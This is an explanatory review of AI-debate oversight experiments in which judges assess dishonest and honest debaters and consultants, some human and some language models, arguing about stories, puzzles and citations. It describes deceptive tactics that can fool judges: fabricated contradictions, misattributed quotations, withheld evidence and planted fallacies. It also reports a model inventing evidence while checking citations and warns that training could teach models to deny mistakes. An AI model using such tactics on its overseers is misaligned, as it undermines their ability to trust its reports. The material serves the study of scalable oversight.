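Michael and colleagues did not let judges read the story, but judges could question the debaters and continue the debate for as long as they wanted. The 19 participants, who both debated and judged, included 12 students from the university's debate team. The debaters wrote their opening statements without seeing each other's. They then took turns, with up to 750 characters each, of which at most 250 could be quotations. The judge's screen highlighted verified quotations, which confirmed that the words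 were in the story but not what they meant.

After each round, the judge gave a probability for each answer, which the debaters could see, and could also comment and ask questions. The judge then ended the debate or asked for another round. In 91% of debates, the judge's initial probabilities were between 45% and 55%, so the experiment shows little about judges with strong prior beliefs. Later studies examined such judges.

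The judge's score was

*S* = log₂ *p* − 0.05*t*,

where *p* is the probability that the judge finally gave to the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who says 50% and stops at once scores −1. Apart from the penalty for length, a judge who is 90% sure scores −0.15 if right and −3.32 if wrong, and one who is 99% sure and wrong scores −6.64. Over many debates, judges do best by reporting what they actually believe. The penalty is small. For a judge who is 90% sure, another round is worth its cost if it raises this to 92%. A debater's score was log₂ of the probability that the judge gave to that debater's answer. It had no penalty for length, so a debater who expected to lose had no reason to lose quickly.

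The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which the consultant had twice as much space as a debater. In both formats, they tested people and GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, as the debaters and consultants, and used only people as judges.

| | Sessions | Accuracy | Average rounds | Average judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate between people | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | −0.89 |
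| Consultancy with a person | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | −1.24 |
| Debate between copies of GPT-4 | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | −1.20 |
| Consultancy with GPT-4 | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | −1.16 |

With human arguers, judges were ten percentage points more accurate in debate than in consultancy. Michael and colleagues estimated that even a judge who knew the story could reach only about 92.5% accuracy, because some questions are ambiguous or have the wrong answer marked as correct. Human consultants who defended a wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. In every format except debate between people, the average judge would have scored better by reporting 50% confidence at the start and ending the session there. Judges were overconfident even in debates between people. When they were at least 95% sure, they were right 88% of the time.

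The comparison has weaknesses. The debates began in February 2023, but the researchers only developed the consultancy format in June, and the group of participants changed in between. After a correction for differences between judges, debate's advantage remained statistically significant, but barely (*p* = 0.049).

With GPT-4, debate had no advantage. Judges rated how well the debaters engaged with each other's arguments at 1.6 out of 5, compared with 2.5 for human debaters, and 35% of the text that GPT-4 quoted repeated earlier quotations. In one debate about why a Russian spy sold weapons to Cubans, both copies of GPT-4 cited the same line round after round, each to support its own answer, until the judge gave up and called the debate circular. An opponent does little to help the judge if it cannot show where a claim conflicts with the story. GPT-4 was also bad at defending wrong answers.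 Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant defended a wrong answer and 74% when it defended a correct one.

#### Why the two projects disagree

Michael and colleagues suggest several reasons why debate helped their judges but not the judges in 2022. Their debaters had to defend every claim for as long as the judge had doubts, which discouraged lying, and the judge could ask for missing context. The 2022 judges could also skim the story and may have paid little attention to the arguments.

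Another reason is that the projects used different baselines. In 2022, judges who saw no arguments still had the story and a selection of relevant quotations. In 2023, judges who saw no debate had only a single adviser, who was wrong half the time. The 2023 result therefore shows that judges do better with a debate than with one unreliable adviser. It does not show that a debate is better than reading the relevant passages for a few minutes, and the 2022 results suggest that it may not be.

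### Why judges got debates wrong

Michael and colleagues read every debate and consultancy between people that ended in a wrong verdict and labelled the causes. The shares they report fit 24 wrong debates and 25 wrong consultancies, so a single debate accounts for about four percentage points. These were the main causes:

| Cause | Wrong debates | Wrong consultancies |
|---|---|---|
| The honest side did not present important evidence when it was needed | 46% | 20% |
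| The judge missed a clear argument by the honest side | 38% | 20% |
| The dishonest side played to a false intuition of the judge | 29% | 24% |
| The judge ended the session after one round | 25% | 8% |
| A debater did not respond to the opponent | 21% | 0% |
| The judge misread the question | 17% | 4% |
| The judge went by superficial behaviour | 13% | 8% |
| The question was faulty | 13% | 4% |
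| The judge stopped right after switching to the other answer | 8% | 4% |
| The honest side said something false and was found out | 8% | 4% |
| The judge could not get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant | – | 52% |

A debate could receive several labels, so the shares for debates add up to 242% across all categories, including a few rare ones not listed here. That is an average of more than two labels for each wrong debate. For example, an honest debater might leave out the best quotation, and the judge might then overlook the second-best one and stop after the first round.

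The percentages are also shares of the errors. Judges missed a clear argument in 38% of the debates they got wrong, or about nine of all 154 debates (6%). Nobody counted how often judges missed a clear argument but still picked the right answer, so the overall rate of missed arguments is unknown. The figure for ending debates early also leaves out correct verdicts. In a debate about *The Five Hells of Orion*, the judge stopped after one round, 99% sure, because a prisoner would hardly be excited to be in a cell. The verdict was correct, so this debate does not appear in the table.

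The table does not give a hit rate, because a "clear argument" may be either a contradiction in the opponent's case or a piece of direct evidence. It also gives no false-alarm rate, because it has no category for judges who believed a fabricated objection, although Michael and colleagues mention that dishonest debaters sometimes convinced the judge that the honest debater had lied.

Michael and colleagues find the table encouraging on the whole. More skilled debaters would leave less evidence unused, which could remove the most common cause of error in debates. In consultancy, by contrast, more skill would make it even harder to get evidence out of a dishonest adviser. But dishonest debaters would improve too, and Michael and colleagues acknowledge that their judges may have done well partly because the dishonest debaters missed strategies that would have worked.

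### A tear that the judge overlooked

A debate about the story *The Avenger* ended with a missed contradiction. The narrator, Robert, is a superhuman whom the scientist Peter Karson helped create as a being of pure logic. In the opening scene, Robert has just killed Peter. The judge had to decide whether Robert is conflicted because he has feelings about the killing (the correct answer) or has been completely won over by cold logic.

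The honest debater quoted Robert's line from the opening scene, "A tear was trickling down my cheek." The dishonest debater quoted a speech in which Robert says that he does not comprehend hate, fear, joy or love. If he had fully embraced logic, Robert would not be crying over the man he had killed. He makes the speech before the killing, so it can't show how he felt afterwards.

The question was about the story's opening scene, so the judge needed information from early in the story. But the judge criticized the honest debater for relying on such information, assigned a 70% probability to the wrong answer, and ended the debate. The judge scored −1.74 as a result, while another round would have lowered the score by 0.05.

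The debaters wrote their openings without seeing each other's, so neither could point out that the two quotations conflict. The judge had to notice the conflict alone, like the readers in the experiments by Frick and Schüler. A judge who stops after one round never sees the debaters respond to each other, which is the main advantage of having an opponent.

In a debate between two people about the Russian spy, a further round let the judge correct a mistake. The correct answer was that the spy sold the weapons to the Cubans so that he could use them as scapegoats. The honest debater quoted a passage in which two Cuban agents are under arrest and someone has found "a cache of small arms and ammunition". The judge nevertheless wrote that this debater had not mentioned arms at all and gave the other answer 70%, but let the debate continue. The honest debater protested, and the judge looked again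 and apologised. After the third round, the judge gave the correct answer 99%.

### Honest debaters caught in false statements

Further rounds did not help in two other debates, in which the honest debater said something false. One was about the title of Haley's *Jupiter's Joke* (1954). A smuggler, Casey Ritter, travels to Jupiter to trade stolen emeralds to a race of scorpion-like creatures for their secret of anti-gravity. According to the answer marked as correct, the joke is that the creatures are less dangerous than people thought. According to the other answer, they are tricking Casey and plan to steal the emeralds and hold him for ransom.

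In the opening statement, the honest debater wrote that the emeralds were already on Jupiter. The dishonest debater quoted a sentence showing that they had been hidden on Mars, and accused the honest debater of lying. The honest debater admitted having read the story too quickly and explained that the location made no difference, because Casey needed the emeralds only to bargain with. The judge then asked for an explanation of "the lie", and the honest debater admitted the mistake again. In the verdict, the judge wrote that this was the second time the debater had told a "flat-out lie". The judge added that this alone was enough to vote for the other side, and gave the wrong answer 90%.

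The judge may have counted one mistake twice, or may have been thinking of an earlier suspicion. The honest debater had quoted a line saying that the scorpions are "not ferocious", and the judge called this disingenuous because the line comes long before Casey meets any. The line does appear in Haley's story, where a fellow prisoner who has been to Jupiter says it to Casey. But the debater had presented it as something Casey learns when he goes there, so the judge had some reason to be suspicious.

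The dishonest debater's case had a much more serious flaw. When asked for evidence of the ransom plan, a central part of the answer, this debater conceded that there was no direct evidence and said the story stopped too early. The debaters' version did leave out the ending. In the complete story, the queen of the scorpions trades openly, hands over the plans and lets Casey go. The joke is that the anti-gravity does not work on Earth, so neither answer explains the title well. The judge nevertheless penalized the other debater for misplacing some emeralds.

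#### A lie that the honest debater did not need

The other debate was about Harness's *Stalemate In Space* (1949). Evelyn, a telepath, hides among the enemy under a false identity and meets their commander, Perat, who can also read minds. The correct answer was that Perat trusts Evelyn because she has fooled him, and the incorrect answer was that he manipulates her because he has probed her true consciousness.

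The dishonest debater quoted a sentence in which Perat's mental probe examines "the artificial memories she supplied". The quotation conflicts with the answer it was meant to support, because artificial memories are not her true consciousness. The dishonest debater also quoted a sentence saying that Perat never takes his probe from her mind while she dances for him. The honest debater pointed to the artificial memories and quoted the story's next sentence, which says that the probe was not too difficult to elude. The judge moved to 75% for the correct answer.

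In the same speech, however, the honest debater made a false claim. The dishonest debater had argued that Perat made Evelyn shoot her own father, and the honest debater replied that another woman had fired the shot. Over the next two rounds, the dishonest debater quoted passages that placed Evelyn on the balcony with Perat, and the honest debater could not identify the other woman. The judge had noticed that the dishonest debater never answered the point about eluding the probe, but did not mention this in the verdict and gave the wrong answer 99%.

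Michael and colleagues describe this as a deliberate lie by a debater who thought it would help. The lie was unnecessary. In Harness's story, Evelyn does shoot her father on Perat's orders, but Perat doesn't know the man is her father and seems to suspect nothing afterwards. An honest debater could have used the scene as evidence of how thoroughly she had fooled him. The dishonest debater also overlooked that, just before the shooting, Perat does read one unguarded thought about his own character, which would have been better evidence for the wrong answer than anything either side quoted.

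In this debate the judge accepted a correct objection and still reached the wrong verdict. The objection was to a false statement about who fired a shot, and the judge treated it as if it settled whom Perat trusted. This differs from the simple model, in which a judge who accepts a true accusation against one side learns something about the answer.

### What punishing lies does to a debate

In the original proposal by Irving and colleagues, a judge would automatically rule against a debater caught in a lie. This rule makes sense if the debaters are perfect, because an honest debater would then never say anything false. Michael and colleagues dropped it because their debaters sometimes misread the story, and a judge who has not read the story can't always tell whether someone has lied. They asked judges only to estimate which answer the question writer had marked as correct.

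The judges developed the rule themselves. They usually turned strongly against a debater they had caught in an obvious lie. Michael and colleagues expect this rule to become more useful as debaters improve and honest ones make fewer mistakes.

How useful it is to catch a debater in a false statement depends on how often each side appears to lie. Suppose, using invented figures, that judges catch dishonest debaters in a false statement in 50% of debates and honest ones in 10%, independently. Judges then catch only the dishonest debater in 0.5 × 0.9 = 45% of debates and only the honest one in 0.1 × 0.5 = 5%. A judge who votes against the only debater caught is therefore right in 90% of these cases, which makes this a good rule but does not justify 99% confidence.

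Now suppose dishonest debaters start making false accusations, and judges believe enough of them to find honest debaters "lying" in 30% of debates. The judge then finds fault only with the dishonest debater in 35% of debates and only with the honest one in 15%, so the same rule is now right in 70% of the cases it decides. A dishonest debater gains more from a successful false accusation when judges punish lies more heavily.

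Under the scoring rule, a false accusation hurts the accuser only if the judge holds it against them, but the honest debater has to use part of the next 750 characters to respond. Admitting a mistake can also hurt a debater, as it may have done in the debate about Jupiter. Training under such a judge could teach a model to deny its mistakes.

A judge can discourage false accusations by asking for evidence. In a debate about the story *Cosmic Yo-Yo*, the question was why a woman named Starre could claim an asteroid. The honest debater quoted Starre's explanation that, by common law, asteroids up to a certain size belong to whoever is on them, and added that she had no reason to lie. The dishonest debater called the second claim a lie and insisted that Starre was deceiving the people she was talking to, because her grandfather had bought the asteroid. The judge asked for evidence of the deception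 and the purchase. The dishonest debater offered a motive for the deception but no passage about a purchase, and the judge's confidence in the correct answer rose from 85% to 91% and then 99%.

This works when the alleged lie has no basis in the story. It would not have helped the honest debaters in the other two debates, because they had said something false. There the judge could have asked whether the answer depended on the false statement. The emeralds' hiding place has nothing to do with how dangerous the scorpions are, and Perat accepts Evelyn's false memories regardless of who fired the shot. But if the judge is lenient, a dishonest debater could try out lies on minor points and withdraw each one when the opponent finds it. A sensible judge would still count repeated false statements as evidence, but give them less weight when they don't affect the answer.

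### Extra rounds and better judges

Michael and colleagues propose requiring judges to continue for at least one more round after the first round and after any change of mind. Of the debates judged incorrectly, 25% ended after one round and another 8% ended immediately after the judge switched answers. Correcting all of these, about eight debates, would have raised accuracy from 84% to about 90%. This is an upper limit because some judges would have kept their wrong answer, and because an extra round also gives the dishonest debater another chance to mislead judges who would otherwise have answered correctly. The rule would not have changed the debates about *Jupiter's Joke* and *Stalemate In Space*, which lasted three and four rounds.

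A compulsory round also doesn't solve the problem that nobody can answer the final speech. Debaters have a reason to stay truthful in that speech only if they don't know it is the last, so Michael and colleagues recommend leaving the debate's length open.

They also suggest giving judges stronger incentives to be right. The judges earned an hourly wage regardless of their scores and competed only for places on a leaderboard. The penalty of 0.05 was low enough to make another round worthwhile in most cases of doubt, but judges still stopped early. Michael and colleagues suspect that their formula failed to account for the time and effort of judging another round.

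Training might help with the errors that more rounds don't fix. Accuracy varied widely among the judges. The two best were right in all 36 debates they judged between them, and everyone in the top half was right at least 90% of the time. Some of this variation is probably luck, since many judges saw only a few debates, but it suggests that skill also matters.

The researchers held regular feedback sessions in which participants discussed what had gone wrong. One piece of advice was to ask a consultant to extend particular quotations, or to quote from a part of the story that had not come up, and then explain the new text. A dishonest consultant may have to contradict an earlier claim to do so. Another was not to trust debaters merely because they are responsive to the judge. By the time these sessions became regular, most participants already had plenty of practice with debates between people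 and talked mainly about consultancies and GPT-4. The study therefore did not test whether training helps judges recognise real contradictions or dismiss false accusations.

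## Verified quotations and citations

A judge who has not read a story cannot tell whether a debater describes it correctly, but a program can at least check the debater's quotations. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used such a check in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, in which language models debated about QuALITY stories. Their judges were more accurate with debates than with a single adviser. Michael and colleagues had earlier found no such advantage for debates by GPT-4.

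### How the check works

The debaters put each quotation between tags. A program marks the quotation as verified if the same words appear in the same order in the story, ignoring punctuation and capitalization, and as unverified otherwise. It doesn't check text in ordinary quotation marks, which judges are supposed to distrust as well. Human judges saw verified quotations in green and unverified ones in yellow.

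This check makes small errors. It ignores punctuation, so it would accept "No danger lay ahead" as a quotation from a story that reads "No. Danger lay ahead." It also rejects an honest quotation if the debater mistypes a single word.

The debaters were copies of GPT-4-Turbo, a leading model at the time. They wrote 16 versions of each argument, and another copy of the model, which had not read the story, picked the most persuasive. Debates had three rounds, and each debater could write up to 150 words per round. Consultants could write twice as much. The 21 human judges answered questions about 47 stories.

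| What the judge had | Human judges | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question and two answers | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |
| The whole story | – | 92.5% |

Human judges were no more accurate when they could question the debaters between rounds. More persuasive debaters improved the model judge's accuracy, while more persuasive consultants lowered it. The stronger debaters also used more verified quotations and fewer invented ones.

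Khan and colleagues tested how much quotations affected a model judge's accuracy. The judge was less accurate without them, because dishonest debaters could lie more easily. It was more accurate when it saw only the quotations than when it saw both quotations and arguments.

In another test, they took finished debates and relabelled one side's verified quotations as unverified. At first this made no difference, because the model judge gave unverified quotations as much weight as verified ones. After they rewrote its instructions, the judge followed the labels, so its accuracy was high when they relabelled the dishonest side's quotations and low when they relabelled the honest side's. If the program wrongly marks an honest debater's quotation as unverified, such a judge is likely to count that against the debater. They ran no comparable test with people, but 13 of the 16 human judges who answered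 a questionnaire said they relied mostly on quotations.

Human judges misjudged 12% of debates and 22% of consultancies. In 67% of the debates they misjudged, the honest debater had chosen quotations poorly, and in 26% the honest debater had not responded properly to the opponent. In 25% of them (about 3% of all debates), the judge had misread the debate or overlooked key evidence. In 74% of the misjudged consultancies, the judge had failed to get the decisive evidence from a dishonest consultant. None of the listed causes was a judge believing a fabricated objection.

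### What a word-for-word check leaves open

The check stops debaters from passing off invented text as a quotation, but it does not show who is speaking, when, or what is in the next sentence.

In one debate, the dishonest debater claimed that a boy named Eddie taught his neighbour Teena about isotopes on a hike, and quoted his explanation. The quotation was genuine, but Eddie gives the explanation later, at dinner. The honest debater pointed this out and quoted the question from Teena's mother that prompted the explanation. The judge assigned the correct answer a probability of 85%.

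Another debate was about what a man named Paul is doing in Tangier. Paul and the narrator are both visitors from other planets. Paul says he is researching human flesh for a meat company, and the narrator replies that he is scouting for thrill-seeking tourists. The dishonest debater quoted the narrator's reply and attributed it to Paul. The honest debater objected twice, but only repeated Paul's own words, which don't show who is speaking. The judge noticed that no quotation contained anything like "said Paul", and gave 55% to the wrong answer, partly because the program had highlighted the dishonest debater's quotation.

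Khan and colleagues attribute this error to the honest debater's poor choice of quotations. The next line of the story, in which Paul frowns and complains that such tourism could spoil a lot of good meat, would have helped. Still, the judge did not accept the honest debater's objection, which was correct.

A debater can also leave out evidence. In one consultancy, the judge had to decide why nobody in a small town knows a man called Haron Gorka. The consultant argued that Gorka was using a fake name, and quoted several townspeople who had never heard of him. It did not quote a line about "visiting every habitable star system", which supports the correct answer, that he is an interstellar visitor. The judge asked whether he might be one, got no useful reply, and assigned the wrong answer a 55% probability. Checking quotations cannot flag a passage that nobody quotes, but an opponent could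 have quoted this one.

Finally, a debater can claim that two genuine quotations conflict when they don't. Suppose that a story about a shipwreck contains these sentences, several pages apart:

- "The lamp burned all night."
- "Fog lay over the point from dusk."
- "No ship saw a light."

The question is whether the lighthouse keeper lit the lamp, and the correct answer is yes. The honest debater quotes the first sentence. The dishonest debater quotes the third and argues that the two contradict each other, so the first must be the keeper's lie. The program marks both quotations as verified, and a judge may take this as support for the alleged contradiction, even though the program has not checked whether the sentences contradict each other. The sentence about the fog shows that both can be true, but the honest debater has to find and quote it.

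*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) treats missing context as a problem only if adding it would change the verdict, as it would here. A fact-checking system described in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) has a stricter rule. To refute a claim, a model must copy the words it disputes and cite text that states an incompatible fact. In the shipwreck story, the incompatible fact would be that the lamp was out, which no sentence states. A program enforces the rule, but another model decides whether the cited text refutes the claim. That model can also make mistakes, especially when the evidence is inconclusive, as the conflict checker in *Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation* did.

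Systems also differ in what they accept as a match. *GRACE* (2026), a set of questions about Canadian law, accepts quotations made of separate fragments, as long as each fragment occurs word for word in the act. It does so because a language model often joined the opening of a provision to the relevant subparagraph and left out the text in between. This is a legitimate way to quote a law, but a plain search would mark the quotation as fabricated.

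In the debate about Tangier, this looser check would have helped the dishonest debater. The narrator asks Paul what he is doing on Earth, and later gives a speech about tourists. The debater could have joined the question to the speech so that the speech looked like Paul's answer, which is how the debater described the exchange in the last round. The system in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* accepts only continuous passages, so it would reject this splice, but it would also reject the legal quotations. A program could instead accept both and show the judge where the gaps are.

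### Debates without an information gap

Debaters in these experiments find relevant passages for the judge and argue about what those passages mean. To see how much the arguing helps, researchers can let the judge see everything the debaters see.

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested debate on a large scale, using nine sets of questions. Three sets came with an article that only the debaters could read. Five had no article and covered mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge. The last combined text with images that everyone could see. The debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro. The table compares each judge's accuracy after a debate with its accuracy when it answered the question itself.

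| Judge | With an information gap | Text questions without one |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B (the weakest) | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (*p* = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No significant difference (*p* = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (same model as the debaters) | Better | Worse |

On the questions with images, debate made no significant difference. When judges could read the article themselves, they all did better than with a debate. Khan and colleagues had already seen the same pattern in smaller tests. GPT-4 did worse on nine of ten benchmarks when it judged debates between copies of itself than when it answered alone.

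Much of debate's advantage on stories therefore seems to come from finding evidence. Kenton and colleagues point out that quotations alone had helped the model judge more than quotations with arguments, and that extra rounds did not help, which suggests that attacking an opponent's argument added little. In 2022 experiments by Parrish and colleagues, human judges also did no better with arguments than with quotations alone. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025), which also uses QuALITY, argues instead that hiding the text forces the judge to rely on the arguments, so the result depends more on reasoning skill. But a judge can also rely on the quotations inside the arguments.

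Finding evidence is still valuable, particularly when two opponents look for it and each has a reason to quote what the other left out. But recognising a contradiction is a different skill, and an experiment with an information gap can give a good result even if the judge is poor at recognising contradictions.

Kenton and colleagues read 12 debates about logic puzzles in which Gemini 1.5 Pro, their best judge, chose the wrong answer. The puzzles state all the facts, such as that Fae is a cat, and the wrong answers contain reasoning in which some statements have been negated. The judge therefore had all the information it needed to spot the contradictions, but it made a logical error in 11 of the 12 debates, often after the honest debater had correctly identified the flaw. Among 12 wrong verdicts on general-knowledge questions, the most common cause (6 cases) was an ambiguous question that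 the dishonest debater interpreted in its own favor.

They also studied debates in which one debater defended the answer the model believed, which is closer to how developers would use the method. When a consultant argued alone for the answer it believed, weak judges mostly agreed, whether it was right or wrong. Adding an opponent made judges much better at rejecting wrong answers, but also somewhat more likely to reject right ones. On questions with an article, the model chose the right answer 88% of the time, so rejecting right answers had the larger effect, and judges were more accurate with the consultant than with debate. For training, better rejection of wrong answers may still be worth the lower accuracy.

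The judges may have lacked practice. Kenton and colleagues suspect that developers train models mainly to answer questions directly, and that training them to judge debates would help. Kenton and colleagues also did not train the debaters. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that others have since trained debaters on QuALITY by having them debate copies of themselves, which raised the judge's accuracy by about 4%.

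More recent experiments rely less on hidden texts. Carro and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 debate before less capable models and human non-experts, and gave the debaters no privileged access to the correct answers.

*VeRA* (2026) reports a much larger benefit from debate on 58 reasoning problems with 195 proposed answers. A single GPT-5.2 judge accepted 18% of the wrong answers and rejected 48% of the correct ones. With debate, these figures fell to 2% and 36%. However, debate used up to 25 model calls per answer while the single judge used one, so some of the gain may come from the extra computation. A fairer comparison would give the single judge 25 attempts.

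### Citing outside sources

Outside the laboratory, debaters would often cite published work, as they do in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025). The judge then needs to know whether the source exists, says what the debater claims, and is relevant to the question.

Checking that a cited work exists is the easiest part, because a program can look it up in a database. Invented references still get past human reviewers. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of nearly 300 papers with at least one invented reference at three leading language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025. *CiteAudit* (2026), a benchmark for automatic checkers, covers invented titles as well as wrong authors, venues and identifiers. The difference between an invented paper and a wrong detail matters in a debate, because an opponent could present a slip, such as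 a wrong year in a reference to a real paper, as proof that the paper does not exist.

*SemanticCite* (2025) points out that a database lookup cannot show whether an author has described a source accurately. Authors often describe sources inaccurately. Liu and colleagues cite a review of medical journals that found errors in 25.4% of citations, about half of them major. Estimates from individual studies range from 6.7% to more than 80%.

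Liu and colleagues tested how well eight models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, detect such errors. They collected 1,453 citations, each with the passage it relied on, and sorted the faulty ones into nine types. When the models reasoned before answering, their average score for naming the type of error rose by 13.0 points out of 100, but their score for deciding whether there was an error rose by only 1.4. Every model struggled most with errors that require understanding the passage, such as stretching a finding about Twitter to all social media. Changed numbers and reversed findings were easier. The test doesn't require models to find the right passage, and its errors are artificial, so real citations may be harder to check.

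Models that check citations can also invent evidence. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) gave GPT-5 legal passages whose citations pointed to the wrong page. Many of the passages quoted the cited case word for word. In 92% of the hard wrong-page cases that GPT-5 wrongly approved, the quoted words were not on the cited page. One cited page was about competition between Atlantic City casinos, but GPT-5 wrote that the case "explicitly says" something about misleading statements that was nowhere on the page. A simple text search would have caught nearly all of these misses, so it makes sense to run one before asking a model, and to run it on the model's own quotations too.

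False alarms matter as well, because a debater can use a checker's warning as an objection. When debaters cite more carefully, a larger share of the warnings are false. Suppose, with invented rates, that a checker catches 80% of faulty citations and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones. Then 27% of its warnings are false if 25.4% of citations are faulty, and 64% are false if only 6.7% of citations are faulty.

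It is harder to check whether a source bears on the point. *Understanding before verifying* (2026) uses separate labels for sources that are on an unrelated topic, sources that are on a related topic but never address the claim, and sources that contradict the claim. These labels help against fabricated contradictions, because a source that doesn't address a claim can't refute it. But they describe only how a source relates to the sentence that cites it. The phrase about rabbits in a snare, from the 2022 debate about the alien ship, would pass as evidence of a trap, even though a trap is consistent with both answers.

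## Detective debates with planted fallacies

A program can check a debater's quotations, but not the reasoning built on them. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu and colleagues at Brown University tested how well people can judge that reasoning. Language models debated who had committed the crime in a detective story and were told not to invent facts. In most debates, one model was also told to use fallacies, jargon or another rhetorical device. Human judges tended to favour the model that used the device, whether it accused the culprit or an innocent suspect.

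### Four mysteries and 68 debates

The four stories are puzzles from a website where readers vote on which suspects are guilty. In one, a school's star quarterback disappears. In the others, a thief steals a necklace, a briefcase or a trophy. The honest debater accuses the culprit, and the dishonest debater accuses the innocent suspect who looked guiltiest to the website's readers. Both debaters know the story, but the judge reads only the debate.

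Each debate has six turns. The debaters first recount the case without accusing anyone, each selecting facts that suit their side. Each then makes an argument and finally a rebuttal. Liu and colleagues generated one plain debate per story and then had a model rewrite one side of it with one of four devices:

- Anchoring: the debater keeps returning to one early fact and asks only whether later evidence outweighs it.
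- Fallacies: the debater relies on one of seven faulty forms of argument, such as generalising from a single incident.
- Jargon: the debater describes ordinary facts in legal or technical language.
- Verbosity: the debater adds another reason, with its own facts and explanation.

Each device appears on both the honest and dishonest sides, in two versions per side, so there are 4 × (1 + 4 × 2 × 2) = 68 debates.

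The instructions for the debating model include an example of a straw man, the fallacy of attacking a claim that the opponent did not make. In it, one lawyer argues that a single timestamp is uncertain, and the other replies that the defence wants the jury to believe "that no digital record can ever be trusted". A plain reply would address the one timestamp. The straw man is a fabricated objection, and a judge could expose it by checking what the first lawyer said.

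Another example, a false dilemma, comes close to a fabricated contradiction. A lawyer claims that the witness's account of meeting the defendant at the scene must be either accurate in every detail or entirely made up. But the witness could be honest and still have mistaken someone else for the defendant.

When the model rewrote one debater's argument and rebuttal, the other debater's speeches stayed as they were in the plain debate. This isolates the effect of the device, but it also means that no opponent answers the fallacy. Liu and colleagues conclude that presentation can sway judges even when the other side has an opportunity to respond, although the opponents in their experiment were responding to the plain version of the case. The experiment therefore tests whether judges notice a fallacy by themselves, not whether they would recognise one that an opponent had pointed out, as debate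 relies on them to do.

### Why only the pooled result is significant

After excluding people who read implausibly fast or failed a simple question about the story, Liu and colleagues had 369 participants. Each judged one debate and earned an extra $0.50 for picking the culprit. Participants chose the first speaker 66.9% of the time when the first speaker used a device, and 49.7% of the time when the second speaker did. Half of this difference, 8.6 percentage points, is the average shift towards the debater who used the device.

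| Device | Judges | Shift towards its user (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 74 | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Fallacies | 76 | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Jargon | 75 | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Verbosity | 72 | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |
| All four | 297 | 8.6 | 2.9 to 14.2 |

The remaining 72 participants judged plain debates.

The pooled shift is statistically significant (*p* = 0.002), but none of the individual shifts is, because each is estimated from fewer judges. The standard error, the usual measure of an estimate's uncertainty, halves when the number of judges quadruples. It is about 5.6 points for a single device and 2.9 points for all four together. The pooled shift is three standard errors from zero, while the 7.1-point shift for fallacies is only 1.3. A shift of that size would be just significant with about 175 judges instead of 76.

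The pooled result therefore shows that the devices worked on average. Fallacies may have contributed as much as the other devices, since the four estimates differ no more than chance would explain (*p* = 0.956), but they may also have had no effect. The study is even less informative about particular fallacies, because it spreads seven of them over 16 debates.

Verbosity had the largest estimated effect, but it is an odd example of a bias. In the sample text, the plain version says that muddy footprints connect a man named Daniel to a garden. The verbose version adds that someone broke the latch on the rear gate and that Daniel was seen nearby, so a judge who finds it more convincing may simply be responding to the extra evidence. The other three shifts average 7.8 points, which by a rough calculation would still be significant.

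Judges of the plain debates chose the first speaker 70.8% of the time. When the first speaker used a device, that speaker's share fell to 66.9%. When the second speaker used one, the second speaker's share rose from 29% to 50%. The average gain of 8.6 points therefore combines a small loss for first speakers with a gain of 21 points for second speakers. The difference between the speakers may be partly luck, because only 72 judges saw plain debates.

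Judges were more accurate when the honest debater spoke first (63%) than second (41%). Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to speaking order, but the order was the same in every debate about a given story, so the two stories in which the honest debater spoke second may just have been harder to judge.

The judges did no better than chance overall, and the reported counts imply that they picked the culprit in about 51% of both plain and manipulated debates. The devices could hardly change this average, because honest and dishonest debaters used them equally often. The website's readers, who had the whole story, did better in at least one case, the theft of the trophy, where 1,161 blamed the culprit and 190 blamed the innocent rival. Only 51% of the debate judges who explained their verdict on that story were right. People who learn so little from a debate may also be unusually easy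 to sway.

#### Judges who noticed something wrong

After the verdict, participants answered questions about biased argument, which the questionnaire defined as features of style, presentation or reasoning that might influence a judge. Some bias was reported by 54% of those who had read a debate with fallacies and 49% of those who had read a plain debate. If we treat these as a hit rate and a false-alarm rate, the judges could barely tell the two kinds of debate apart. Only 6 of the 76 judges of fallacious debates identified both the right debater and the right type of device.

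Across all four devices, judges who correctly named the manipulated side had voted for it 48% of the time, while the other judges had done so 63% of the time. Noticing a device may protect a judge, but people who have just voted against a debater may also be more willing to call that debater biased. The judges who named the correct side were about as accurate as the others (52% and 51%). Half of the debaters who used a fallacy in this experiment were honest, so a judge who distrusted all of them would have distrusted honest debaters too.

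### Debates that had already swayed a model

Six language models judged each manipulated debate before people saw it. Liu and colleagues kept a debate only if at least one model changed its verdict towards the manipulated side and none changed the other way. Otherwise they generated a new version. In 10 of the 16 debates with fallacies, only one model had changed its verdict.

The shift of 8.6 points therefore describes arguments that had already worked on some judge, so it does not estimate how much a typical fallacy or piece of jargon helps. It may be the more relevant figure for the safety of debate, because training also selects arguments that work, over many more attempts. Liu and colleagues did not train their debaters, so they cannot say whether a trained model would discover these devices.

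The selection also makes it harder to know what caused the shift. A speech that a model rewrites until it sways a judge may become more persuasive for reasons unrelated to the fallacy, such as a clearer account of the evidence. One could test this by rewriting the plain speeches without adding any device and putting them through the same screening. If people also shifted towards those speeches, the devices would explain only part of the effect.

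### Judges who reasoned from inconsistencies

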